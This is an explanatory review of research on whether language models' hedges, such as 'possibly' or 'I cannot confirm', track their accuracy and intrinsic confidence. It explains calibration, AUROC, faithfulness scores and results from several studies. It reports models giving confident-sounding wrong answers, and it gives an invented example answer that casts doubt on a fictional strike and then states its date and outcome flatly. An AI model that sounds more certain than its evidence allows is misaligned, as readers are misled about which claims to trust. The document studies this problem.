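# Do language models' hedges track their accuracy? Stated uncertainty and the detail that follows it

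## What a hedged answer claims, and the terms needed to judge it

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text how to continue text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use language models to answer questions. Their answers often contain hedges, which are words or phrases that lower commitment to a claim, such as "I think", "possibly" or "I cannot confirm this". When a person hedges, the listener usually has a reason to check the claim. Researchers study whether the same is true when a language model hedges, which depends on whether its hedged claims are wrong more often than its plain ones. They also study what happens in the rest of an answer after a hedge.

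Suppose someone asks about the Dock Hill miners' strike. As far as anyone knows, there was no such strike. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built the name from pieces of real event names for a benchmark of things that do not exist. The following answer is an invented example, not a model's output.

> I cannot confirm that the Dock Hill miners' strike took place. It began in March 1911, when about 400 men walked out. The cause may have been a cut in the rate paid for coal from wet seams. Eleven weeks later the owners reversed half of the cut, and the men went back to work.

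The first sentence is hedged ("I cannot confirm"), and so is the sentence about the cause ("may have been"). The sentences about the date and the settlement are not. "About 400" makes the number less precise but doesn't cast doubt on the walkout. Some definitions of hedging are broader. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), for example, counts any word that softens a statement, including "somewhat". The pay cut is only a possibility in the third sentence, but in the fourth the owners reverse half of it.

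This is a hedge-then-elaborate answer, which flags a claim as uncertain or unverifiable and then adds specific content that depends on that claim. To judge such an answer, a reader has to break it into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves. The sentence about the date contains at least three (the strike began in 1911, it began in March, about 400 men walked out). The reader also has to decide on the hedge scope, the set of sentences to which a hedge applies. A charitable reader applies the opening caveat to the whole answer, as if every later sentence began with "if the strike took place", while someone who skims the answer and copies out the date treats the date as unhedged.

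Even on the charitable reading, each detail should sound at least as doubtful as the strike, but in the constructed answer the date and the settlement sound far more certain. The strike cannot have begun in 1911 unless it took place, so the date can never be more probable than the strike. If, for example, there is a 30% chance that the strike happened and, if it did, a 20% chance that it began in 1911, the date has a 6% chance of being right (0.3 × 0.2).

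### Why a model may be unable to check a claim

A claim is unverifiable if the model can't check it when it answers, whether or not the claim is true. A model without a search tool has only the text in front of it and what training left in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It can do little more than check a claim against what it recalls. Recall is often enough for well-documented facts, but in several situations it can't be.

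- The thing does not exist. No amount of training data settles the year of the Dock Hill strike. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, a benchmark of questions that a model should not answer outright, file such questions under "false premise".
- The event happened after the training data ends. The training data may even hold an answer that used to be right, such as the name of the previous office-holder.
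- The fact is private, or nobody recorded it. What two neighbours agreed to pay for a fence is perfectly definite and appears in no corpus. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, built a laboratory version: they gave models a document with one value blacked out and asked for that value.
- The question omits what it refers to. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, took a question about Geronimo's tribe and cut it down to "Of which tribe was this chief?" Kirichenko and colleagues give a case with higher stakes, in which a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight.
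- The claim concerns the model's own inner states. "I am 60% sure" is a claim of this kind, and so is "I cannot confirm". Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, warn that a model may learn a shortcut such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, in which case the hedge reflects the question and tells nobody anything about the model's state.

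Other people can often answer questions that the model cannot. Şenol and colleagues distinguish questions that nobody can answer from questions whose answer exists but is unavailable to the model, and nearly everything in the list above is of the second kind. Tools also change which answers are available. With a search engine, a model can check last week's election result but not the price of the fence.

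An unverifiable answer can still be correct. In August 2026, Şenol and colleagues put 3,000 questions to fourteen models, ranging from older systems such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.4-mini and Claude 5 Sonnet, with search and other tools switched off. One quarter of the questions concerned documented but very obscure facts, which the researchers expected the models to have trouble recalling. On these, 23.6% of the replies were correct and carried no qualification. On events after the models' training data ended, the figure was 4.8%, presumably because some events are predictable and some guesses are correct. The scoring allowed no correct answers for invented entities or blacked-out values, though a guess at a blacked-out figure could in principle be right.

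The obscure facts are a borderline case, because an outsider cannot tell whether a model lacks a fact or has stored it but cannot retrieve it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use a behavioural test instead. They reword the question many times without adding hints, and treat the knowledge as accessible if any version produces the correct answer. Whether a model can retrieve a fact can therefore depend on how the question is phrased.

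Even the claim that the Dock Hill strike never happened is an inference. Jung and Gonen kept only names with no match in a large web corpus, and they concede that a few of those names may refer to something real. If someone found a record of a Dock Hill strike of March 1911 in a county archive, the constructed answer would prove partly true, even though it wasn't based on any information about the strike.

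### Sampling and intrinsic confidence

A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything it has written so far. The software then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. So when the model writes the year of the strike, its input already includes the opening caveat, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that the year will reflect it.

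The finished text also doesn't show how probable the drawn token was. Suppose a sentence needs a year, and the model gives 1911 a probability of 0.3 and splits the rest among a dozen other years (a simplification, since a year may take several tokens). If the model draws 1911, the sentence reads the same as it would if 1911 had had a probability of 0.99.

Asking the same question again recovers some of the lost information, because the model may answer differently. Wording varies more than substance. Kim and colleagues ran a Llama model under different decoding settings, which control how the model samples its output, and got identical text only 34% of the time. They also sorted each outcome into a category, such as an accessible or an inaccessible fact, and the categories agreed 85% of the time. Researchers who compare repeated answers therefore look at meaning and ignore phrasing.

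Intrinsic confidence is how strongly the model itself favours an answer, and repeated asking is the usual way to estimate it. Yona and colleagues take an answer A, ask the same question k more times, and count the contradictions:

intrinsic confidence in A = 1 − (number of repeated answers that contradict A) / k

In their example, "1961", "I think he was born in 1961" and "August 4, 1961" all count as agreeing on Barack Obama's year of birth. If a model answered the Dock Hill question ten times, giving 1911 three times and some other year seven times, its intrinsic confidence in 1911 would be 0.3.

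A model can have high intrinsic confidence in a false answer. If it is asked for the date of a strike that never happened and says 1911 on all ten runs, its intrinsic confidence in that date is 1.

### Abstention

Abstention means declining to answer, including by writing "I don't know" or asking for missing information. Some replies, such as the constructed one, both decline and answer, and researchers differ on what counts as abstention.

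In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) treat abstention as a scale from 0 (the model simply answers) to 1 (it fully abstains). They call the range in between "partial abstention", and their example is close to the Dock Hill pattern: "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." Kirichenko and colleagues classify each reply as either abstaining or not. Their definition of abstention includes caveats and partial answers, so the opening sentence of the Dock Hill reply might be enough for it to count. Şenol and colleagues label qualified replies with substance separately from outright abstentions, but count both as restraint. Sadi and colleagues judge a reply that commits to a candidate answer by whether that answer is correct. The same four-sentence Dock Hill reply could therefore count as an abstention, a cautious reply or an error, depending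 on the scheme.

Whether a request for missing information counts as a wrong answer or an abstention can shift results a good deal. In May 2026, Sadi and colleagues collected 1,420 replies to factual questions from five open-weight models (Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B). Their two raters agreed closely, but both had marked many replies that only asked for the missing information as wrong answers. An audit reclassified 247 replies, about 17% of the total, as abstentions. Researchers similarly disagree about the word "hallucination", which some apply to any false content and others only to confident errors.

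From here on, an abstention is a reply that gives no answer to the question. A hedged answer is a reply that expresses doubt and then answers anyway. A hedge-then-elaborate answer is a hedged answer that also adds specific details to the doubtful claim.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of claims at that confidence that are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct claims from wrong ones. People often confuse the two, but a model can be calibrated without discriminating at all. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every claim is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader tell which claims are correct.

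If a model answers 1,000 questions, marks every answer "60% sure", and gets 600 right, it is perfectly calibrated. But the labels don't help a reader tell which 400 answers are wrong, because every answer has the same one. Yona and colleagues use the same case to argue that calibration does not imply discrimination.

Another model might also get 600 out of 1,000 answers right but sort them by confidence. It marks 500 answers "90% sure", of which 450 are correct, and the other 500 "30% sure", of which 150 are correct. This model is just as well calibrated, and its labels are useful because a reader can cut the error rate from 40% to 10% by keeping only the "90% sure" answers, though this discards 150 correct ones.

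AUROC measures this difference. It is the probability that a model marks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random correct one, with ties counting half. The model that always attaches "60% sure" produces only ties, so it scores 0.5, which is chance level. The sorting model scores 0.81, and perfect separation would score 1.0.

Discrimination can also exist without calibration. If the sorting model wrote "99% sure" and "95% sure" in place of "90% sure" and "30% sure", its AUROC would stay at 0.81 because the order of the answers would not change. But its stated confidence would be far too high for a model that is wrong 40% of the time. The labels would still be useful to a reader who had learned how often the answers with each label are correct, but they would badly mislead a new reader.

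When discrimination is weak, avoiding wrong answers means withholding many correct ones, even if calibration is good. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with a 25% error rate, near-perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing errors to 5% by abstaining on the doubtful answers meant losing 52% of the correct ones. The data are synthetic, so the exact figure depends on how they shaped the confidence scores, but some loss occurs wherever right and wrong answers share the same confidence, because a cut-off that removes the wrong ones also removes the right ones.

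### Three comparisons

"Do the hedges mean anything?" can be read as three separate questions, and evidence on one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The most practical version of the question compares a model's words with its accuracy. For example, are claims with "possibly" wrong more often than claims without it, and by how much? Both calibration and discrimination are part of this comparison. It requires many claims and an answer key, because one false date is very little evidence of how often claims with "possibly" are wrong in general.

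A different comparison is between a claim's wording and the model's intrinsic confidence in it. Decisiveness measures how certain the claim sounds to a reader, from 0 to 1. When a claim's decisiveness matches the model's intrinsic confidence, the model shows faithful uncertainty. Measuring this requires repeated sampling but no answer key, so a model can do perfectly well and still mislead. For example, if a model gives the same false date, 1911, on ten runs out of ten and states it flatly, its wording matches its intrinsic confidence. If its answers instead vary over many years and it writes "perhaps 1911", the hedge fits both its low confidence and the fact that the date is wrong.

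The remaining comparison is between an answer's opening caveat and the sentences that follow it. In the Dock Hill answer, the caveat is fine by itself, but the problem is that later sentences state the date and the settlement without a hedge. To find this problem, a reader has to go sentence by sentence and decide how much of the answer the caveat covers. "March 1911" sounds nearly certain if the caveat covers only its own sentence, and much less certain if it covers the whole answer. Methods built for short answers tend to miss this problem. Sadi and colleagues, for instance, give each reply a single code for its wording (hedged, qualified or assertive), which is reasonable when the reply is one name or one number. But a coder who marked the whole Dock Hill answer as hedged would miss that the date was stated without a hedge.

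## How the match between words and accuracy is measured

To compare a model's hedges with its accuracy or intrinsic confidence, which are both numbers, researchers first have to score how certain each phrase sounds, usually from 0 to 1. Any error in this scoring carries over into the later results.

### Turning a hedge into a number

The oldest method is to ask people what probability a phrase suggests to them. Fagen-Ulmschneider (2023), in *Perception of Probability Words*, traces the question to Sherman Kent of the CIA, who in 1964 proposed a fixed scale for intelligence reports on which "almost certain" meant about 93%. When 23 NATO officers later put numbers on sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia", their answers did not follow the scale, even though the officers knew it.

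Fagen-Ulmschneider's own survey, from 2019, asked 123 people (mostly undergraduates) about seventeen phrases. These are some of the answers:

| Phrase | Median answer | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–98% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 80–95% |
| We believe | 75% | 65–85% |
| Probably | 70% | 60–75% |
| Likely | 70% | 65–75% |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 10–30% |

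These ranges leave out half of the respondents, so the full disagreement is larger. Collins's *Words of estimative probability* describes a survey of 1,700 people in which the middle 90% of answers ran from 55% to 90% for "likely" and from 20% to 80% for "real possibility". A researcher who enters 0.5 for "real possibility" chooses the midpoint of a range that covers most of the scale.

The seventeen phrases also cover little of what models write, and leave out "I think", "possibly" and "I cannot confirm". Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, therefore collected ratings of whole sentences. They had GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, and sampled 10,000 sentences from the answers. Five paid online workers rated each sentence from 0 to 100.

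Tao and colleagues then discarded about three quarters of the ratings. Their instructions had told workers to give 0 to any outright refusal to answer, but some workers had given 100. The researchers identified the workers who consistently followed this rule and computed the mean and standard deviation of these workers' ratings at each level of confidence. They then kept every worker's ratings that lay within one standard deviation of the mean, which left 12,762. The test set contains the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings. Much of what they removed was probably careless work, but the filter also removes honest disagreement, so readers look more unanimous in the test set than they are. The test set is also lopsided, with 988 sentences at the "moderate" level and only 11 at "completely uncertain".

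Tao and colleagues used the ratings to train a mapper, a small language model that takes a sentence and outputs one confidence score. Its mean squared error on the test set was 50.7, or a typical miss of about 7 points out of 100. GPT-5 missed by about 14 points when they just asked it for a score, and by about 17 with a prompt from earlier research. But the mapper had an advantage because its training ratings came from the same survey and passed through the same filter as the test ratings, while GPT-5 had to guess how these particular workers would respond. The mapper is also much cheaper and faster, taking 1.3 seconds to score a benchmark that took GPT-5 more than ten minutes.

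Most other researchers use a large language model as a judge. They show it an answer, along with a few scored examples, and ask how decisive the answer sounds. Tao and colleagues borrowed their prompt from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024). That paper defines a claim's decisiveness as the probability a reader would give that the claim is true, judging only by the answer's wording. Yona and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini Ultra, by putting hedges from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey into 100 answers. The judge's average score for each hedge broadly agreed with the survey.

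An average can look right when the individual scores are poor. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar check on 300 answers, comparing each answer's score with the average human rating for its hedge. The 2024 set-up had a correlation of only 0.21 with the human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. *MetaFaith*'s own prompt, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, reached 0.67. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.88 on short texts with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Judges have evidently improved, so a decisiveness score from 2024 and one from 2026 are not really the same measurement.

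"I cannot confirm" is harder to score than "probably" because it can sound both doubtful about the claim and certain that the model doesn't know. Tao and colleagues told their raters to give such refusals 0. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) told their judge models to score a sentence towards 100 if it abstains by firmly pointing out that information is missing, and towards 0 if it contains an abstention. A judge could defend either score for the opening sentence of the Dock Hill answer. If the score is supposed to measure how confident the answer sounds about the strike, it should be low. A high score would measure only how firmly the model declines to vouch for the strike.

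### Comparing the numbers with accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and hedges 20 of its answers. An answer key gives the following (invented) results:

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Plain | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

Hedged answers are wrong more often than plain ones (60% versus 40%), but most errors carry no hedge. The hedges mark only 12 of the 44 wrong answers (27%), along with 8 of the 56 correct ones (14%). Discarding every hedged answer would lower the error rate only from 44% to 40%.

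AUROC summarises this by comparing every wrong answer with every correct one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the wrong answer is more doubtful + ½ × ties) / all pairs

Pairing each of the 44 wrong answers with each of the 56 correct ones gives 2,464 pairs. In 576 of them (12 × 48) only the wrong answer has a hedge, and in 256 (32 × 8) only the correct one does. The other 1,632 pairs are ties, because both answers have a hedge or neither does, and each tie counts as half. AUROC is therefore (576 + 816) / 2,464, or about 0.56, which is not much better than chance.

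AUROC can be low even when the hedges are in the right places. If all 20 hedged answers had been wrong and the total number of errors had stayed at 44, AUROC would still only have been 0.73, because the other 24 errors would have been unhedged, just like the correct answers. So it helps to know both a model's AUROC and how often it hedges.

With only two kinds of wording, AUROC depends on which one sounds more doubtful, and the exact numbers don't matter. Calibration does depend on the numbers. Suppose that every hedge in the example is "probably", which gets the survey median of 0.7, and that every plain answer gets 1. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort n answers into bins by stated confidence and compute:

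ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average stated confidence. The example has two bins:

ECE = 0.2 × |0.4 − 0.7| + 0.8 × |0.6 − 1| = 0.06 + 0.32 = 0.38

Nearly all of the error comes from the plain answers. Readers disagree about what "probably" means, but this hardly matters here, since using 0.6 or 0.75 instead would only change the result to 0.36 or 0.39. The disagreement would matter more for a model that hedged most of its answers.

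ECE has some well-known weaknesses. Overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out, and the result can change with the choice of bins. Marking every answer in the example "56% sure" would also reduce ECE to 0, although a constant label can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The Brier score avoids bins by scoring each answer separately:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

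Here pᵢ is the stated confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The example scores 0.386. If the wording had conveyed the true rates, 0.4 for hedged answers and 0.6 for plain ones, the score would have been 0.240, so bad calibration accounts for 0.146 of the total. Saying "56% sure" every time would score 0.246. Even with perfect calibration, the distinction between hedged and plain answers improves the score by less than 0.01, because it separates correct from wrong answers so poorly. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so a poor score can come from either.

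Tao and colleagues leave abstentions out when they compute ECE, but include them with a confidence of 0 when they compute AUROC. Including them is reasonable, since a model that says "I don't know" in the right places is discriminating. But it can make hedges look better than they are. If the model in the example also abstained on 25 further questions, and these counted as not correct, AUROC would rise from 0.56 to 0.72 without any change to the hedges. An AUROC that includes abstentions measures hedging and abstaining together, so it is a poor measure of how informative a word like "probably" is.

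### Comparing the numbers with intrinsic confidence

The measures above all need an answer key, but a measure of faithful uncertainty doesn't. Yona, Aharoni and Geva score an answer with N assertions (roughly, atomic claims) as follows:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |dec(Aₙ) − conf(Aₙ)|

For each assertion Aₙ, dec is its decisiveness and conf is the model's intrinsic confidence in it. Suppose a model answers "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", a judge gives the two assertions decisiveness scores of 1 and 0.5, and the model's intrinsic confidence in them is 1 and 0.9. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so the answer scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The model loses points because it hedged a claim it was fairly sure of. It would lose just as many if it stated a claim flatly when its confidence was 0.6, though most readers would probably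 consider that the worse mistake.

The average of this score over a set of questions depends heavily on the model's usual level of confidence. A model that never hedges always has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness on each claim equals its confidence. If its confidence is 0.95 on 90 questions and 0.25 on the other 10, its average score is 0.88, even though it did not hedge on the 10 doubtful answers. Another model that never hedges would score lower if it were less confident.

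To correct for this, Yona and colleagues use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness scores in each bin, and then average the bins with equal weight. The example has only two groups, so the doubtful answers now count for half of the result and the score falls to 0.60. A model that never hedged would score 0.5 if its confidence covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

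The 2024 paper uses 0.5 as the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence, and Yona and colleagues describe it the same way in 2026. That baseline is right for a model that always sounds certain, but other uninformative wording scores higher. If a model puts "probably" (0.7) in front of everything and its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average distance between the two is 0.29, so the model scores 0.71. If everything it wrote sounded like an even chance, it would score 0.75. The 2026 paper puts typical scores for state-of-the-art models at 0.5 to 0.7, so a model could match the top of that range by using one hedge everywhere. This doesn't show that the models do this, but a cMFG above 0.5 isn't enough to rule it out. Ruling it out also requires checking that decisiveness rises with confidence, which the 2024 paper does by plotting one against the other.

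Equal weighting also causes problems when some bins are nearly empty. If 950 of 1,000 answers fall in the top confidence bin, the other 50 determine nine tenths of the score. Gani and colleagues found this problem with large reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer and whose average confidence often stays within a narrow range. Their variant, cMFG*, puts an equal number of answers in each bin and weights each bin by the width of the confidence range it covers. The resulting score is more stable, but it covers only the range that the model uses. By their account, a model that never hedged and whose confidence always lay between 0.7 and 0.9 would score about 0.8, so 0.5 is no longer a valid baseline.

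### Estimating intrinsic confidence

The confidence in these formulas is estimated from repeated answers. Yona, Aharoni and Geva used 20 answers per question and had the judge model identify contradictions. On 100 examples, the judge's estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with estimates from the researchers' own labels, so deciding whether two short answers conflict seems to be much easier than deciding how certain a sentence sounds.

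An estimate from twenty samples is still somewhat noisy. If half of a model's possible answers contradict the original, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.11, or 0.16 with ten samples. A gap of 0.1 between decisiveness and confidence on a single claim may therefore be noise, although such errors matter less when researchers look at many claims.

When answers are long, a repeated answer may not mention the claim at all. The 2024 method assumes that each sample contains the same assertions in the same order. Liu and colleagues instead check whether each sample supports the claim, and count a sample as half consistent if it neither supports nor contradicts it. Under this convention, a true detail that a model rarely includes gets a confidence near 0.5, the same as a detail that half the samples affirm and half deny.

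There are other ways to estimate confidence besides repeated sampling, and they give different results. Gani and colleagues applied three estimators to the same reasoning traces. The first uses the model's hidden states (the internal numbers it computes while reading and writing), the second uses the probabilities of candidate tokens, and the third resamples each step of the reasoning. For QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, average confidence on a set of very hard expert questions was 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70 respectively, while accuracy was 11%. Faithfulness subtracts confidence from decisiveness, so the two have to be on the same scale, and it isn't clear that they are. For instance, Gani and colleagues make the token-based estimate fit between 0 and 1 by dividing it by 8 and capping the result at 1.

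The bigger problem with repeated sampling is errors that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They took a model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as that answer, and as an inconsistent error if any did not.

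Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods could tell each type of error from correct answers, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12B Mistral model. One method, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores on self-consistent errors are almost inevitable, because the researchers selected these errors for their lack of variation. Correct answers can vary a little between samples, so semantic entropy can rate them as more uncertain than the errors.

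The results for other methods are more informative, because the way the errors were selected did not guarantee them. These methods retained some signal on self-consistent errors, but much less than on inconsistent ones. When the models judged their own answers, AUROC fell from 0.67–0.85 on inconsistent errors to 0.53–0.75 on self-consistent ones. For detectors trained on the models' hidden states and tested on a different data set, it fell from 0.86–0.92 to 0.69–0.79.

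Tan and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5 models from 3B to 72B parameters and Llama models from 1B to 70B, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. These models are all from 2024, and newer ones may differ. Different models tend to make different self-consistent errors, however. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of those made by Qwen2.5 14B, so a second model can catch some mistakes that asking the first one again would miss.

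A self-consistent error that the model states flatly gets a perfect faithfulness score, so faithfulness can't stand in for a comparison with accuracy.

### Treating a hedge as a range of readings

A single decisiveness score for "probably" doesn't show that some readers take it to mean 60% and others 75%. To keep this information, Yeh and colleagues represent a hedged statement by a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean, α / (α + β), is how certain the statement sounds on average. The sum α + β, which they call the concentration, is higher when readers agree more. Beta(8, 2) and Beta(0.8, 0.2) both have a mean of 0.8, but the first describes readers who mostly agree and the second describes readers whose answers are scattered, many near 0 or 1.

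Their measure, Faithfulness Divergence (FD), is supposed to capture how surprised readers would be to learn whether the statement is correct. They treat the distribution as a prior belief and update it with one observation, adding 1 to α if the statement is correct or 1 to β if it is wrong. They then measure how far the belief has moved:

FD = (α + β) × KL(updated distribution ‖ original distribution)

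KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Yeh and colleagues multiply it by the concentration because a belief that readers firmly share takes more evidence to shift. For Beta(8, 2), FD is about 1.80 if the statement is wrong and 0.12 if it is correct. "Faithfulness" means something different here than in the 2024 formula. FD compares wording with the truth, so it needs an answer key, and it does not use the model's intrinsic confidence.

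Yeh and colleagues tested FD on four groups of answers from Llama 3.1 8B. It was highest (2.93) for confident-sounding wrong answers on which readers agreed, and 0.49 for those on which readers disagreed. Expected versions of the Brier score and other standard measures didn't rank the four groups in the order Yeh and colleagues predicted. But that order follows from their definition of surprise, so the test shows that the formula works as designed and leaves open whether people are surprised in this way. The two groups of confident-sounding wrong answers also differed in average confidence, which was 0.81 where readers agreed and 0.66 where they disagreed.

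The readers in this study were language models. Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B each scored a statement three times, and Yeh and colleagues fitted the distribution to the nine scores. The models' scores correlated at 0.85 with the human ratings of Tao and colleagues, although the prompt included rating profiles from that data set. The correlation compares average scores, so it doesn't show whether the spread of the nine model scores resembles the spread among human readers.

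FD also rewards some behaviour that a reader wouldn't want. For a mean of 0.8, lowering the concentration from 20 to 1 reduces FD from 1.90 to 0.90 when the statement is wrong and from 0.12 to 0.09 when it is correct, so a phrase scores better in both cases if readers disagree about what it means. FD can also reward underconfidence, because when readers agree closely, a model that is right 80% of the time gets its lowest average FD by sounding about 67% sure. Yeh and colleagues state that FD is not a proper scoring rule, which would give the best average score when the stated confidence equals the true probability. They recommend FD as a diagnostic alongside calibration error, and they use it to evaluate a system that rewrites hedges.

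### Reading a hedge by the model's own usage

All of these measures interpret hedges as people do, or as judge models imitating people do. But a model could use hedges consistently in its own way, for example by writing "perhaps" only when nearly all of its answers to a repeated question agree. This would mislead an ordinary reader, but someone who had learned the model's habits could still understand it.

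Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this with thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They define the marker internal confidence (MIC) of a hedge E, for a given model and set of questions, as the average intrinsic confidence of the sentences that contain it:

MIC(E) = (1/S) × Σ conf(s), over the S sentences s that contain E

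If a model writes "I think" in three sentences, and its intrinsic confidence in them is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the MIC of "I think" is the average of those values, 0.7. Calculating it doesn't require anyone to judge how certain "I think" sounds. Liu and Cohan also treat the absence of a hedge as a marker, so unhedged sentences have a MIC too.

They use seven statistics to see whether these values are stable and distinct. To test stability, they compute each marker's MIC on one set of questions and check how well it predicts the model's confidence in sentences with that marker, both on new questions from the same task and on other tasks. They also measure how much a marker's MIC varies between tasks and whether the markers keep the same ranking across tasks. To test whether the markers are distinct, they measure how far apart the MICs are within a task. Finally, they use two correlations to check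 whether MICs rise and fall with the model's accuracy and with its cMFG across data sets.

Each of these statistics can mislead when read alone. A model that is about equally confident in everything it writes will have very stable MICs, but its hedges will be useless because they all go with about the same level of confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings had a correlation of 0.86 between tasks, but this fell to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out the plain sentences. Much of the apparent order came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, and the order among the hedges was much less consistent.

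Like faithfulness, MIC does not measure whether answers are correct. If a model attaches "certainly" to errors that it repeats on every run, "certainly" will have a high and stable MIC. The method also simplifies how models write. Liu and Cohan told the models to use at most one marker per sentence and discarded sentences that had more. They also ignored markers that appeared fewer than ten times, which could easily exclude a rare but strong caveat.

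The method also assumes that a hedge applies only to its own sentence. In the Dock Hill answer, "I cannot confirm" would count as a hedge on the first sentence only, and "It began in March 1911" would count as plain. If the date changed from run to run, the low confidence would reduce the MIC of plain sentences, even if a reader would have applied the earlier caveat to the date.

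## What experiments on short answers find

Questions with one-line answers make it easiest to check whether hedges track accuracy, because a grader can compare each answer with a key and a hedge usually applies to only one claim. Results differ noticeably between studies that record the hedges models produce unprompted and studies that tell models to hedge when they are unsure.

### Hedges that nobody asked for

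Sadi and colleagues told five open-weight models to answer "accurately and concisely" and didn't mention confidence. Of their 142 questions, 78 were general knowledge, mostly trivia. The other 64 were specialist questions, about half of them from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Before scoring any responses, the researchers publicly registered their hypotheses, including that a model would still sound confident when it was wrong.

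Each question appeared once in full and once without the person or thing it asked about. The models gave 1,169 answers and abstained on the other 251 prompts. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 200 |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 969 |
| Total | 518 | 651 | 1,169 |

Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%). Wrong answers were also more likely than correct ones to contain a hedge (24.7% versus 11.1%). After adjusting for differences between questions and between models, the odds of a hedge were about 2.5 times as high for wrong answers as for correct ones (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9).

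The absence of a hedge was much less informative, because 75.3% of the wrong answers had none. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56. Discarding every hedged answer would have lowered the error rate only from 44% to 40%, and would have removed 72 correct answers. Across the five models, the share of errors without a hedge ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

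The questions with a missing referent are a harder test, because a model has to pick a chief before it can answer "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing information, or declined, on 33.7% of these prompts. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. Only 27 of these 471 answers (5.7%) named the assumed referent or mentioned that something was missing. Sadi and colleagues found these by searching for matching text, so they may have missed a few unusual phrasings.

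The models hedged more often when the referent was missing, whether or not they guessed correctly. The hedging rate rose from 8.2% to 16.4% on correct answers and from 22.3% to 27.3% on wrong ones, though the second increase could easily be chance. Unhedged answers were therefore less reliable when the referent was missing. By the same arithmetic as in the table, they were wrong about 49% of the time, compared with about 35% when the question was complete.

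The coding of the hedges is the weakest part of this study. Two raters sorted each answer into "hedged", "qualified" or "assertive", and at first their agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.498 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They reread the definitions and scored the hedging again, as their protocol allowed, and then agreed on all 359 answers that both had scored. Perfect agreement suggests that they had settled on a simple rule, but it doesn't show that the rule matches how readers interpret the answers.

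The coding rule is also debatable, because "qualified", the default code for a plain statement, also covered words such as "likely" and "generally". "He was likely an Apache chief" and "He was an Apache chief" both counted as unhedged. The share of errors without any softening is therefore at most 75.3%, and a finer scale might have given a different AUROC.

Fourteen of the questions were also faulty because they referred to answer options that the models never saw. The models got 92% of their answers to these questions wrong even when given the full versions. All the models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and none was proprietary.

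### What changes when a prompt asks for hedges

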